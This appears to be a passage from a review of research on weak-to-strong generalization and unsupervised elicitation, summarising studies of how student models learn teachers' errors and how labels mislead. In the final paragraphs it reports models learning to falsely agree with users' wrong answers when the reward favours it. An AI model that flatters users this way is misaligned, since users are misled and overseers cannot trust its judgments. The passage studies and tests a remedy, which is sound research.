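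Other studies examine what the student learns from its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because the result depends on which of the teacher's errors the student learns. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and trains the student only on those judged most likely to be correct.

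Consistent human labels can still be poor examples for a model to learn from. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples, where guessing would get 50%. Language models can do this task much better than people, but a model given examples with the human labels did not perform to its full ability.

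One method in the same paper is meant to avoid human labels by searching for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on maths problems, along with methods that, like the vault's reporter, learn from easy questions with known answers. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. The methods tended to pick up whatever feature was most prominent in the model, and a character's opinion could be more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so their result only suggests that it may have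 the same problem.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests why training corrects some errors and teaches others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. If a model already distinguishes true answers from false ones, truth may be the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels, and the model may never learn the scattered mistakes in them. But "agree with the user" is also a simple pattern, and a model will learn it if the feedback rewards it often enough. Christiano and colleagues had also considered favouring simple reporters, but objected that a very complex predictor could make direct translation more complicated than simulating a human.

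Harris and colleagues tested a remedy on one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Ordinary training on this reward left the rate of false agreement at 47.9%, about where it had started. The researchers then described the evaluator's suggestibility in each training prompt, and tested the model with a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. False agreement fell to 21.6% on average, although in three of the nine training runs the model did not learn to use the descriptions. The researchers could describe the suggestibility accurately because they had set it themselves, whereas developers who use real people's ratings would have to estimate it.
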